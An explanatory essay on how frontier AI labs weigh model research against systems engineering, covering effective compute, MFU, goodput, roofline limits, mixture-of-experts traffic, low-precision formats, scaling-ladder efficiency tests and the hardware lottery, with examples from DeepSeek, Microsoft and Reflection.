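# Co-design of models and systems in frontier AI labs: how systems engineering and model research compete for priority

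## Model research, systems engineering and the resources they share

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. They can improve their models through two kinds of work. Model research is work on a model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), data and training methods, which determine what it learns and how. Systems engineering is work on the hardware and software that train and run the model, including the chips, the networks between them and the schedulers that decide which job runs where. This split roughly matches the division into research and engineering in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Co-design means choosing the model and the systems together, before training starts, so that they suit each other.

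A hypothetical lab with 10,000 chips is 20 days into a 60-day training run. On Monday a researcher reports that, in small test models, a new type of layer reaches the same quality with a sixth less computation. Nobody has written fast chip code for it, and the two engineers who could are tracing a network fault in the main run. On Tuesday night that fault crashes the run. The on-call engineer restarts it within minutes, but it takes most of an hour to return to full speed. On Wednesday the systems team asks to stop the run for half a day to install a batch of fixes. On Thursday two groups want the same thousand chips, one to test a training method and the other to serve customers. By Friday somebody has to decide what to do first, but the proposals are measured in computation saved, hours of downtime, chips and weeks of two people's time, which can't be compared directly.

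Reflection trained Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 103 recoveries from interruptions in a main run of 21.9 days, and a restart typically set the run back about an hour. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting.

### What a model does and what it costs

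A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The layers combine the list with the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error, called the loss. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout. A program or another model scores the rollout, and training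 makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Kaplan writes that models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code at this stage.

Labs measure training compute in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the 6 by adding up the forward and backward passes through the model. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or about 4.

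That count leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the architecture that lets each token use information from earlier tokens. The model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so this computation grows with the square of the text's length. It made up only about 2% of the total in Beam's pretraining, but its share is much larger for very long texts.

Beam is also a mixture of experts (MoE), an architecture in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. The compute formula counts only these active parameters, so pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24 FLOPs. The chips still have to hold all 501.3 billion parameters, and the network between them has to carry each token to the chips that hold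 its experts.

Inference is the use of a model to produce output, whether for customers or for rollouts. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each one. *MLSYS·IM* (Vijay Janapa Reddi, 2026) uses the example of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model, whose parameters fill about 140 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte chip can hold. Each chip reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so two chips would need about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters once, and faster arithmetic would not shorten that.

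Labs get around this by serving many users in one batch, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. The KV cache often limits the size of the batch. It stores intermediate values so that the model can produce its next token without reprocessing the earlier ones. Its size in bytes is 2 × layers × attention heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 8 heads of 128 numbers each and 2 bytes per number would need about a quarter of a megabyte per token, or about 25 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Three such conversations would nearly fill an 80-gigabyte chip, even if it held nothing else.

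### Effective compute

To compare Monday's new layer with Wednesday's fixes, the invented lab needs a common unit. The usual one is effective compute:

**effective compute = chips × peak speed × MFU × goodput × time × algorithmic efficiency**

Peak speed is the number of FLOPs a chip could do each second if nothing held it up. MFU (model FLOPs utilisation) is the share of that peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic; the chip loses the rest mostly to waiting for memory or the network. Goodput is the share of a run's time that yields lasting training progress, after failures and restarts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, Amazon, 2026) multiplies the first five factors to get the FLOPs that a cluster can deliver to a model.

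Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a design needs to reach a given capability, relative to the lab's current design. The current design has an efficiency of 1, and a design that needs half the compute has an efficiency of 2. When the two designs differ by a single change, this ratio is the change's efficiency gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

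Here is the invented lab's run, with round numbers that are also invented:

10,000 chips × 2×10^15 FLOP per second × 30% MFU × 90% goodput × 60 days ≈ 2.8×10^25 FLOPs

Suppose the engineers raise MFU from 30% to 36%. The same cluster then delivers about 3.4×10^25 FLOPs in the same 60 days, up from 2.8×10^25. Monday's layer leaves the count at 2.8×10^25 but needs a sixth less computation, so each FLOP accomplishes 1.2 times as much and the total is again equivalent to about 3.4×10^25 of the old FLOPs. Adding 2,000 chips or 12 days would have the same effect.

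People who run labs do think in these terms. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the term "compute multiplier" both for a better architecture and for a more efficient way of running a model on the hardware. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10. The gain in the example is therefore of a common size.

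The other round numbers are also realistic, though slightly optimistic about what engineers achieve. Reflection rated its chips at 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second and reached an MFU of 21% in steady running, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 has no experts to send tokens between, which probably explains part of the gap. The identity also roughly reproduces the compute used to train Beam. Beam's 6,144 chips, at 18% MFU and 77% goodput for 21.9 days, come to 3.6×10^24 FLOPs, within a tenth of the 3.3×10^24 calculated from parameters and tokens.

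Beam's run also shows how much systems work can improve efficiency. Its engineers found that one small routine was occupying the parts of the chip that network traffic needed. Replacing it cut the time per training step by 10%, equivalent to a 1.11x efficiency gain. Later they relaunched the run with a batch of infrastructure fixes, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. This 1.26x gain is larger than most of Amodei's multipliers, but it applied only to the last 3.4 days of the run.

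Gains of this sort have a ceiling, whereas algorithmic efficiency has no known upper limit. Goodput cannot exceed 100%, so a lab at 90% can improve it by at most a factor of 1.11. A lab at 30% MFU can improve MFU by at most a factor of 3.3.

### Where the identity misleads

A lab often cannot improve one factor in the identity without changing the others. If Monday's layer suits the chips badly and MFU drops from 30% to 24%, the lab's effective compute is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a 4% loss. The lab would break even at an MFU of 25%.

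Sarkar and colleagues measured how strong this coupling is in MoE models. They fitted a formula that predicts loss from a model's dimensions, and built a separate model of how fast a cluster would run each design. For a fixed number of FLOPs, predicted loss kept falling as the models grew sparser, with a smaller share of the parameters acting on each token. But on 512 chips the sparsest design needed 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the densest. They then searched for the best design for 256 chips and 20 days. It used 1.23×10^23 FLOPs, about 36% fewer than the design with the highest model FLOPs utilization (MFU), but had a lower predicted loss. Choosing the design with the highest MFU, or the one with the lowest predicted loss for a given number of FLOPs, would therefore give the wrong answer. These are predictions, although the speed model's MFU figures differed from those of real runs by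 less than 15% on average.

Algorithmic efficiency also depends on the scale of the run. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an example with made-up figures: a mixture of experts might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOPs and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. Epoch AI cites a measured comparison between the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOPs to 26-fold at 3×10^16. The researcher who reported a sixth less computation on Monday got that figure from small models, and it may not hold at full size. Epoch AI also thinks that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency.

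Even MFU depends on how it is calculated. A chip does more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so its peak speed depends on the number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses 4-bit numbers for training but calculates MFU against the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, so the result can exceed 100%. Reflection reports that Beam's MFU was 13.7% when it trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000. The calculation leaves out the core attention operations, which increase with text length, so some of that drop is due to useful work being left out. Reflection itself warns against interpreting such differences as differences in efficiency.

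The most serious gap, I would have thought, is in capabilities that depend on a system nobody has built yet.

Beam learned to write software and use tools through reinforcement learning, which required disposable sandboxes, isolated computers where the model could run code and fail safely. Reflection spread these sandboxes over more than 20 clusters in four regions. It built a service around them in which about four to five chips generated rollouts for every chip used for training. In four weeks, about 10,500 chips produced more than 100 million rollouts. Without this infrastructure, higher MFU in pretraining would not have provided the same training. The identity can measure the gain from speeding up work a lab already does, but it has no term for a kind of training the lab cannot yet run.

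### Four scarce resources

Model research and systems engineering both use researchers' time, engineers' time, computing power and calendar time. The identity gives the value of a gain but not how much of these resources it requires, and that often determines which work gets priority.

Calendar time is the easiest resource to measure. Wednesday's half-day stop comes with 40 days of the run left, so it makes up the lost time if the fixes raise goodput from 90% to just over 91%. Monday's layer has to wait for the next run, because putting a new architecture into a half-trained model generally means starting again. The remaining 40 days at 1.2 times the efficiency would equal 48 days at the current efficiency, less than the 60 the lab gets by carrying on. Even in the next run, leaving the whole cluster idle for 10 days while engineers wrote the chip code would cancel the gain, since the other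 50 days at 1.2 times the efficiency equal 60 at the current one.

Thursday's request is harder, because nobody knows what an experiment will find until it has run. The thousand chips are a tenth of the cluster, and giving them to one team means taking them from another. But if they all stay in the main run, researchers can't use them to test new ideas. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it.

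Engineers' time is scarce because the people who can write fast code for a new layer are often the same people who keep the current training run going. A lab can sometimes save their time by changing the model. Early versions of Beam used attention heads of 256 numbers, and Reflection's engineers found a fault in the available chip code at that size. Heads of 128 had better support and did not reduce quality in the company's tests, so Reflection switched, and its experiments could resume sooner.

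AI agents are easing the shortage of human time. The crashing jobs at Anthropic would normally have taken two to three days to diagnose, but the company's model Claude diagnosed them in about two hours. Anthropic now says that writing code and running experiments take almost no human time but still use computing power, and that human review of the code could become the bottleneck. If so, the scarce resources are increasingly chips and people's judgement about which experiments should use them.

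A richer lab faces the same choice. Amodei observes that companies use efficiency gains to train smarter models rather than to spend less, so the computing power that one improvement frees goes straight to the next project. Extra resources help only if they are the ones in short supply. Reddi calls a constraint binding when relaxing it would improve performance the most, while the others have slack. In the invented lab on Monday, the binding constraint on the new layer was two engineers' time, so another thousand chips would not have made it ready any sooner.

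## How chips and networks shape a model's architecture

A chip loses much of its speed waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips. The model's architecture largely determines how much data has to move, so labs adjust the architecture to suit the hardware.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains in unusual detail how DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose models anyone can download, fitted V3 to 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active). DeepSeek has since reversed some of the design choices the paper describes. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) does the same for MAI-Base-1, which has 962 billion parameters (35 billion active). Microsoft trained it on a newer generation of Nvidia chips, as Reflection did with Beam.

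### The roofline model

Engineers estimate how fast a calculation can run with the roofline model:

**attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can read or write. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOPs a calculation does for each byte it moves. On a graph of speed against intensity, the speed limit rises in a straight line until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. Faster arithmetic doesn't help calculations below the intensity where the line flattens, and faster memory doesn't help those above it.

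A chip that does 10^15 FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.35 terabytes per second must do about 300 FLOPs per byte read to reach its peak speed. When a model writes one token for one user, each parameter takes up 2 bytes and is used for 2 FLOPs. That is 1 FLOP per byte, so the chip can reach only a third of one percent of its peak. With 300 users in the batch, the chip does 300 times as many FLOPs each time it reads a parameter, which is about enough to reach the peak.

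Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to use a chip's full arithmetic speed. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes an average of one token in 32, so the batch has to grow to about 9,600 tokens before compute, rather than memory bandwidth, limits the experts' speed. A sparser model does fewer FLOPs per token but needs more simultaneous users to do them at full speed.

A bigger batch doesn't help with the KV cache, because every conversation has its own cache and adding users adds bytes as fast as it adds arithmetic. Storing less for each token does help, and how much to store is an architectural decision.

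### Reading less from memory

In the original form of attention, each head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) has its own two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and the cache stores them all. V3 uses a learned matrix to compress the keys and values of all the heads into one shorter list, and caches only that. Zhao and colleagues put the result at 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in which groups of heads share keys and values. The heads in V3 are somewhat less independent, since they all work from the same compressed list. The lab also has to train the matrix along with the rest of the model, so it has to commit to this design before training.

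V3 can also generate more than one token each time it reads its parameters. A small extra module predicts one more token ahead, and the main model checks that prediction while it produces the next token. The check adds little time because reading the parameters takes most of it. The main model accepts 80–90% of the predictions, and each user receives text 1.8 times as fast, though total throughput falls slightly.

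DeepSeek's later models take both ideas further. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) keeps the guessing module unchanged but replaces the attention design with one that also merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, roughly an eightieth of V3's. DeepSeek trains this model's new guessing module after the main model, and the module proposes five tokens at a time.

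V4.1-Flash also contains a change that I doubt anyone would have tried except to reduce memory traffic. Its predecessor carries several parallel streams of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer mixes them using weights that it calculates from the streams. The chip therefore has to read the streams twice, once to calculate the weights and once to do the mixing. In V4.1-Flash, each layer uses the mixing weights from the layer before, which are already available when the streams arrive, so the chip needs to read them only once. Together with a new routine that does the whole step at once, this halved the step's memory traffic, and DeepSeek found negligible loss of quality.

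### Shorter numbers

Halving the bits in a number format halves the bytes that the chip moves. Chips with circuits for the shorter format usually also do about twice as many operations per second on it, so both parts of the roofline go up. But shorter formats round more coarsely, because an 8-bit format has at most 256 different values and a 4-bit format has at most 16.

According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was the first large open model to use 8-bit numbers in training. Its developers first tried the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, where the relative loss of accuracy against 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%. The model side accepted that loss, while the systems side had to write the training code, which the H800 chip made awkward. To limit rounding errors, the engineers gave every group of 128 intermediate values, and every block of 128 by 128 parameters, its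 own scaling factor. The chip's matrix units could not apply these factors, so the code had to move partial results to general-purpose units for scaling. The matrix units also dropped some digits when adding products.

Sometimes the hardware rules out a better idea. DeepSeek's team designed a logarithmic number format for data sent between chips. In tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, training with the 8-bit version was more accurate than with the standard 8-bit formats. But the team dropped it because converting data to and from it on the H800 chip could add 50–100% in communication overhead.

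V4 stores its experts' parameters in 4 bits. This does not speed up the arithmetic on existing chips, because multiplying 4-bit parameters by 8-bit data has the same peak speed as multiplying two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. Until then the gain is in memory, which matters most for generating tokens according to the roofline model.

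Other labs have been more cautious. Microsoft used 8-bit numbers for many of the large matrix multiplications in training, but 32-bit numbers for sensitive steps such as choosing experts. Reflection trained Beam mostly with 16-bit numbers, although its chips support shorter ones.

### Sending tokens to experts

Experts greatly reduce the arithmetic needed for training. V3 needs about 250 billion FLOPs per token, while Llama 3.1 405B, which has no experts, needs 2,448 billion. But tokens have to travel to their experts and back at every expert layer.

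DeepSeek gives a condition for this traffic that works like the roofline, with the network in place of memory. If the chip computes on some tokens while others are in transit, the network causes no delay as long as

**peak speed ÷ network bandwidth ≤ FLOPs of computation ÷ bytes of communication**

An expert in V4 consists of three matrices of *h* × *d* numbers, where *h* is the length of the list that represents a token and *d* is the expert's inner width. At 2 FLOPs per parameter, processing one token takes 6*hd* FLOPs. The network carries the token to the expert at 1 byte per number and the result back at 2, for a total of 3*h* bytes. The ratio of computation to network traffic is therefore 2*d*, or 6,144 FLOPs per byte for the larger V4 model, whose experts have a width of 3,072. This ratio depends only on the expert's width because *h* cancels out, so a lab that splits its experts into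 more, narrower ones needs a faster network.

V3's cluster fell far short of this condition. In practice, each of its H800 chips could send about 160 gigabytes per second within its eight-chip server but only about 40 to other servers. Even with V4's wider experts, 40 gigabytes per second would support only about 250 trillion FLOPs per second, a quarter of the chip's 16-bit peak.

DeepSeek limited V3's choice of experts to reduce traffic on the slow network between servers. In the setup that Zhao and colleagues describe, V3's 256 experts are spread over eight servers, 32 to a server, and each token goes to eight experts. If those eight were on different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. V3's routing rule allows at most four servers per token. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the fast internal links carry it to the right chips. Under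 this rule, a token whose eight best experts are on six servers has to use some lower-ranked experts. The engineers also had to write the forwarding code, which took up as many as 20 of each chip's processing units during training, and a schedule that overlaps communication with computation.

DeepSeek removed this limit in V4 and kept training efficient by redesigning how it splits the model across chips. It also wrote a routine that divides the experts into waves, so that the chip computes one wave while the network delivers tokens for the next. In inference, this routine ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good code without the overlap.

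Microsoft reduced the traffic without restricting which experts a token could use. MAI-Base-1 has 78 layers, and only every second one contains experts. The others are dense, meaning that every token uses all of their parameters, so they don't send tokens to experts. A design with experts in every layer did about as well per FLOP in Microsoft's tests but took longer to train.

The expert layers also compress each token before sending it to the experts. A shared matrix reduces the token's 6,656 numbers to 3,072, the experts process this shorter version, and another matrix expands their combined result. The router, which picks the experts, still uses all 6,656 numbers. Compression loses some detail, but it helped make room for more experts. The model generation that introduced it also went from 192 experts to 512, and from four per token to eight.

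The new design then created work for the engineers. Compression shrank the experts' matrices, so the chip finished each one sooner and the host processor's delay in starting the next task mattered more. MFU fell from 22% to about 16% when Microsoft AI first ran this generation, although the company had also doubled the number of chips. Faster attention code and fewer delays from the host processor raised it to 20%.

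Microsoft and Reflection both had chips in racks of 72 with fast links between all the chips in a rack, an advantage that DeepSeek lacked for V3. In Beam's cluster, a chip can send 900 gigabytes per second within its rack and 50 to other racks, a ratio of 18 to 1. In V3's cluster, the ratio was about 4 to 1.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text on such a rack. They assume each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token goes to nine experts (eight chosen for it and one shared by all tokens). Each token requires 3 bytes for each of about 7,000 numbers, so an exchange moves 6 megabytes and takes 121 microseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. V3 has 61 layers, and alternating between two batches doubles the time per layer, so a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds. That caps each user at 67 tokens per second. At 900 gigabytes per second, the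 cap would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, since they assume computation never takes longer than communication.

Reflection therefore split Beam to fit the racks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pretraining setup that keeps the pieces of each attention and expert layer within one rack, so tokens never have to leave it to reach an expert. The job uses 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, which leaves 11% out of the main run. Reflection says this lets it pick the best machines in each rack and use the spare ones for less urgent work until something breaks. Beam's 256 experts also divide evenly among 64 chips, but not among 72. Reflection had to build its own scheduler to place jobs this way.

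The rack also limits the model, because a full set of experts has to fit in its memory. Microsoft, which also used 64 chips per rack, ran short of memory. It freed some by moving some intermediate values to the host processor's memory and discarding others, then recalculating them later.

### Sizes that existing code supports

Some constraints come from software that other people wrote for the chip. Microsoft AI originally planned to give MAI-Base-1's compressed token 3,328 numbers, half of the full 6,656. But DeepEP, a library for sending tokens to experts, requires a length divisible by 512, which 3,328 is not. Microsoft AI reduced the length to 3,072 and made the experts slightly wider inside. The total parameter count fell by about 5%, from 1,015 billion to 962 billion, nearly all of it because the experts were smaller. The change removed only about 1 billion of the 35.6 billion parameters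 that act on each token. DeepSeek wrote DeepEP for its own models, so its engineering influenced the shape of Microsoft AI's model.

Beam's attention heads, which Reflection cut from 256 numbers to 128, are a similar case. The faulty code was FlashAttention-4, a widely used routine that computes attention in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fastest memory, so the chip doesn't have to write every comparison between tokens to main memory and read it back. Head size affects how many tokens fit in a block, so developers tune and test such code for particular sizes. Reflection gave up the larger heads so its engineers did not have to write their own attention routine.

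MAI-Base-1 also has attention heads of dimension 128, and Microsoft AI notes that standard components let it use FlashAttention-4. Shared code probably leads labs to use the same few designs. It saves each lab months of work, but a researcher with an unusual idea has to start without it.

### When the chips change

A design that suits one generation of chips may suit the next badly. Reflection discovered the fault with 256-number heads while moving to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H800's. Microsoft also had trouble with attention code on its first Blackwell cluster, where FlashAttention-2 was slow in the mode that gives identical results every time and version 4 was not yet available. Its engineers wrote their own routine, which made training steps 1.06 times as fast. Two model generations later, they replaced it with version 4 for a further speedup of 1.14 times.

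A finished model keeps its architecture even when engineers replace the code that runs it. V3's limit of four servers per token made sense when eight servers held the experts and the links between them were slow. In a single rack with 64 fast-linked chips, the limit would save almost nothing. But V3 learned to use its experts under that limit, and lifting it afterwards would send some tokens to experts they never reached in training. DeepSeek could easily drop the limit only when starting a new model.

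Older chips can be a poor fit for a model too. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the smaller V4 model on AMD chips that have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The software has to unpack the experts' 4-bit parameters during the calculation, which is one of several reasons the chips don't reach their full memory speed. Anyone with a mix of chips has this problem, and so does a lab that publishes a model for others to run.

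But tuning a model to one generation of chips can also help on the next. Blackwell has built-in support for numbers that share a scaling factor in small groups, which DeepSeek had to handle with extra steps on the H800. DeepSeek is similarly betting on chips that don't exist yet by using 4-bit experts in V4.

DeepSeek now gives up some accuracy to avoid depending on one chip manufacturer. The component of V4 and V4.1-Flash that selects which earlier tokens to attend to does its arithmetic in an industry-standard 4-bit format. Other formats were more accurate in DeepSeek's experiments, but this one runs on more kinds of chips. The lab could choose a more accurate format for the main KV cache in V4.1-Flash because the chip converts those numbers before calculating with them, so it needs no special circuits for the format.

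Changing chips can also overturn old research results. DeepSeek decided against its logarithmic format, even though it was more accurate, because the H800 converted it too slowly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chip makers build the conversion into hardware. If one does, the lab will have to compare the formats again.

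## Measuring whether a better design is worth a slower run

A researcher may propose a layer that lowers the loss, and an engineer may object that it will add hours to the run. Microsoft AI and Reflection settle such disputes by converting the improvement in loss into an amount of compute. They train small versions of the new design, work out how much compute the old design would need to reach the same loss, and compare that with the compute the new design needs.

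### The scaling ladder

The small versions form a scaling ladder, a series of increasingly large test models with the same proportions. On Microsoft's ladder, the number of layers determines nearly everything else about a model. The 12-layer model represents each token as 1,024 numbers and has 365 million active parameters, while the 78-layer model uses 6,656 numbers per token and has 35.6 billion active parameters. All models in a comparison train on the same number of tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 for questions about architecture.

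Labs test new ideas at several model sizes because the benefits often shrink as compute grows. At 100 tokens per parameter, training the four smallest models (up to 2.6 billion active parameters) would take about 6×10^21 FLOPs in total, a thousandth of MAI-Base-1's main pretraining. Adding the next two sizes would make the test use more than six times as much compute. But there is a limit to how small the models can be, since Reflection, whose ladder for Beam starts at about 300 million active parameters, found little signal below 500 million.

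### Turning loss into cost

The lab first trains its current design, the baseline, at each size and fits a curve to the results:

**L = A·C^(−α) + E**

*L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of training. *E* is the loss that would remain however much the lab spent. *A* sets the size of the gap above *E*, and *α* sets how quickly spending closes it. If a new design reaches loss *L′* at cost *C′*, the lab solves the equation for the cost at which the baseline would reach *L′*, then divides by *C′*:

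**efficiency gain = [A ÷ (L′ − E)]^(1/α) ÷ C′**

Suppose the invented lab's baseline has *E* = 1.5, *A* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.15, with compute measured in units of 10^21 FLOPs. One unit gives a loss of 2.0. Monday's new layer reaches 1.9865 with the same compute. The baseline would need 1.2 units to match that loss, so the efficiency gain is 1.2. The two losses differ by less than 1%, so a small error in measuring the loss causes a large error in the efficiency gain.

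The loss also depends on which test data the lab chooses. Microsoft averages the loss over nearly 40 private test sets and gives code half of the total weight, so a design that helps mainly with other languages would barely change the average.

### FLOPs and hours give different answers

The formula works with any measure of resource use, and Microsoft has published a case where the result depends on which measure is used. MAI-Base-1 alternates expert layers with dense ones. Microsoft compared this design with the more common arrangement of experts in every layer, both with and without a shared expert, which processes every token. It adjusted the number and size of the experts so that all the designs had a similar ratio of total to active parameters. An efficiency gain of 1 means a design matches the alternating baseline.

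| Experts in every layer | Efficiency gain in FLOPs | Efficiency gain in training time | Extra speed needed to match the baseline on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shared expert | 1.03 | 0.82 | 22% |
| Without a shared expert | 0.94 | 0.73 | 37% |

The alternating layout made better use of training time. The common layout with a shared expert did slightly better per FLOP, but 60 days of training it would get a lab only as far as 49 days with the alternating layout. The alternating layout came out ahead in every category of test, with the common layout scoring at most 0.84 on time in any of them. All these results come from the four smallest models on the ladder, so nobody has shown that the gap is the same at 35 billion active parameters.

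A lab that counted only FLOPs would have thought the choice hardly mattered. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used more than 300 models trained at Ant Group to compare mixtures of experts with dense models by the same kind of ratio, measured only in FLOPs. It found that shared experts and the arrangement of expert and dense layers had only secondary effects.

The last column of the table shows the speedup a researcher would have to request from systems engineers. To match the baseline's time, the shared-expert design would have to run 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 times as fast. Microsoft needed four improvements to speed up an earlier model by that much, raising its MFU from 18% to 22%. One was the attention routine its engineers wrote for Blackwell. Better overlap between network traffic and computation made training about 1.1 times as fast, and two smaller changes each made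 it 1.03 times as fast. The researcher would also need improvements that help only the shared-expert design, because anything that sped up both designs would not close the gap.

A 22% improvement would only bring the design level with the baseline. If the engineers matched the baseline's MFU, an improvement of about 26%, the lab would gain 3%.

### Why most tests count FLOPs

Microsoft nevertheless uses FLOPs in most of its tests. Engineers have often spent years tuning the code for established designs, so a new design looks slower than it would after the same amount of tuning. Counting FLOPs removes the advantage that this tuning gives established designs.

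The fourth generation of Microsoft's models, which introduced compressed tokens, was about 1.21 times as efficient as the third, measured in FLOPs. But MFU initially fell from 22% to 16%, so each hour of chip time was worth only 1.21 × 16 ÷ 22 = 0.88 times as much as before. Once MFU was back at 20%, it was worth 1.10 times as much. A lab that judged the design by its first timings would have rejected it, although the larger cluster probably caused some of the drop in MFU.

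The argument for counting time is that the run will use the code that exists when it starts. A saving in FLOPs is worth nothing to the lab until somebody writes the code to realise it. FLOPs also leave out memory and network traffic, so comparing designs by FLOPs favours those that do less arithmetic and move more data. It probably makes sense to use FLOPs to pick designs worth an engineer's attention, and to choose the design for the next run by how long the run is likely to take once the code is ready.

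Microsoft turned down a large gain in FLOP efficiency when it tested sparser models. With each token still going to eight experts, increasing the number of experts from 256 to 512 improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.19, and increasing it from 256 to 1,024 improved it by about 1.35. Microsoft chose 512 to balance quality against the efficiency of training and inference. It has not published timings for this test, but the break-even point can be calculated from the two factors. Going from 512 experts to 1,024 improves efficiency by a factor of 1.35 ÷ 1.19, or about 1.13, so training would take longer overall if the change reduced training speed by more than about 12%. The change would also nearly double the parameters that the chips have to hold, and Microsoft was already short of memory.

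### The hardware lottery

Judging designs by time increasingly favours the existing design. The lab trains the design that runs fastest, its engineers tune the code for that design, and the next rival has to beat a faster incumbent. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) uses its title term for the wider problem of ideas succeeding because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. She argues that this has delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try something different.

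*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) cites text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps, as a current example of a method that may lose the hardware lottery because it lacks efficient hardware. It also notes that the lottery helps by focusing researchers on methods they can already run.

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) objects more directly. It argues that successful methods are not arbitrary, because they adapt general principles of intelligence, which brains share, to the hardware that exists. That hardware has physical limits of its own. Memory takes up chip area, for instance, so a chip can have only a little of it right beside the arithmetic units. But the essay also describes brain-like analogue hardware as a parallel technology that researchers have explored far less. This concedes much of Hooker's case, since it means that hardware determines which of several workable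 routes people take.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, who work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity, describe two opposing views on the blog Computer Architecture Today. One is that deep learning won fairly because it kept improving with more computing power, and that ideas can be compared more fairly when everyone uses similar chips. The other is that nobody uses different kinds of hardware because they lack support, which nobody builds until the hardware has users. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg favour making today's chips more general, so that new methods can at least run on them.

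Within a lab, the practical question is what it would take to give the losing idea a fair test. Microsoft could rescue its fourth-generation design with software. DeepSeek couldn't do that for its logarithmic number format, which needed a different chip. Counting FLOPs corrects for poorly tuned code, but the lab still needs code that can train the design at all, and how that code works can affect the loss. Microsoft's early software capped how many tokens an expert could accept and dropped the rest. Even when the software dropped few tokens, the cap could change which method of balancing work between experts did best in tests. Microsoft eventually switched to software that drops no tokens.

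Ideas can also fail for reasons other than slow code. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 published changes to the transformer at Tencent. They gave every model the same data and almost the same number of FLOPs, and compared the models' average scores on 12 sets of test questions. Speed did not affect the scores, yet at 1.2 billion parameters only two changes clearly beat the unchanged model.

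Even this test gave the baseline an advantage, because every design used the same training settings. Tian and colleagues found that in big runs, mixtures of experts need much larger batches and a slightly lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) than dense models. They therefore fitted settings separately for each kind of model before comparing them.

### Telling a gain from luck

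Two runs of the same design end with slightly different losses, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Six of the 19 changes in the Tencent test looked better than the baseline at the usual threshold for statistical significance, but only two still did after the researchers corrected for the number of changes they had tried. A lab that tests hundreds of ideas will find many apparent improvements by luck.

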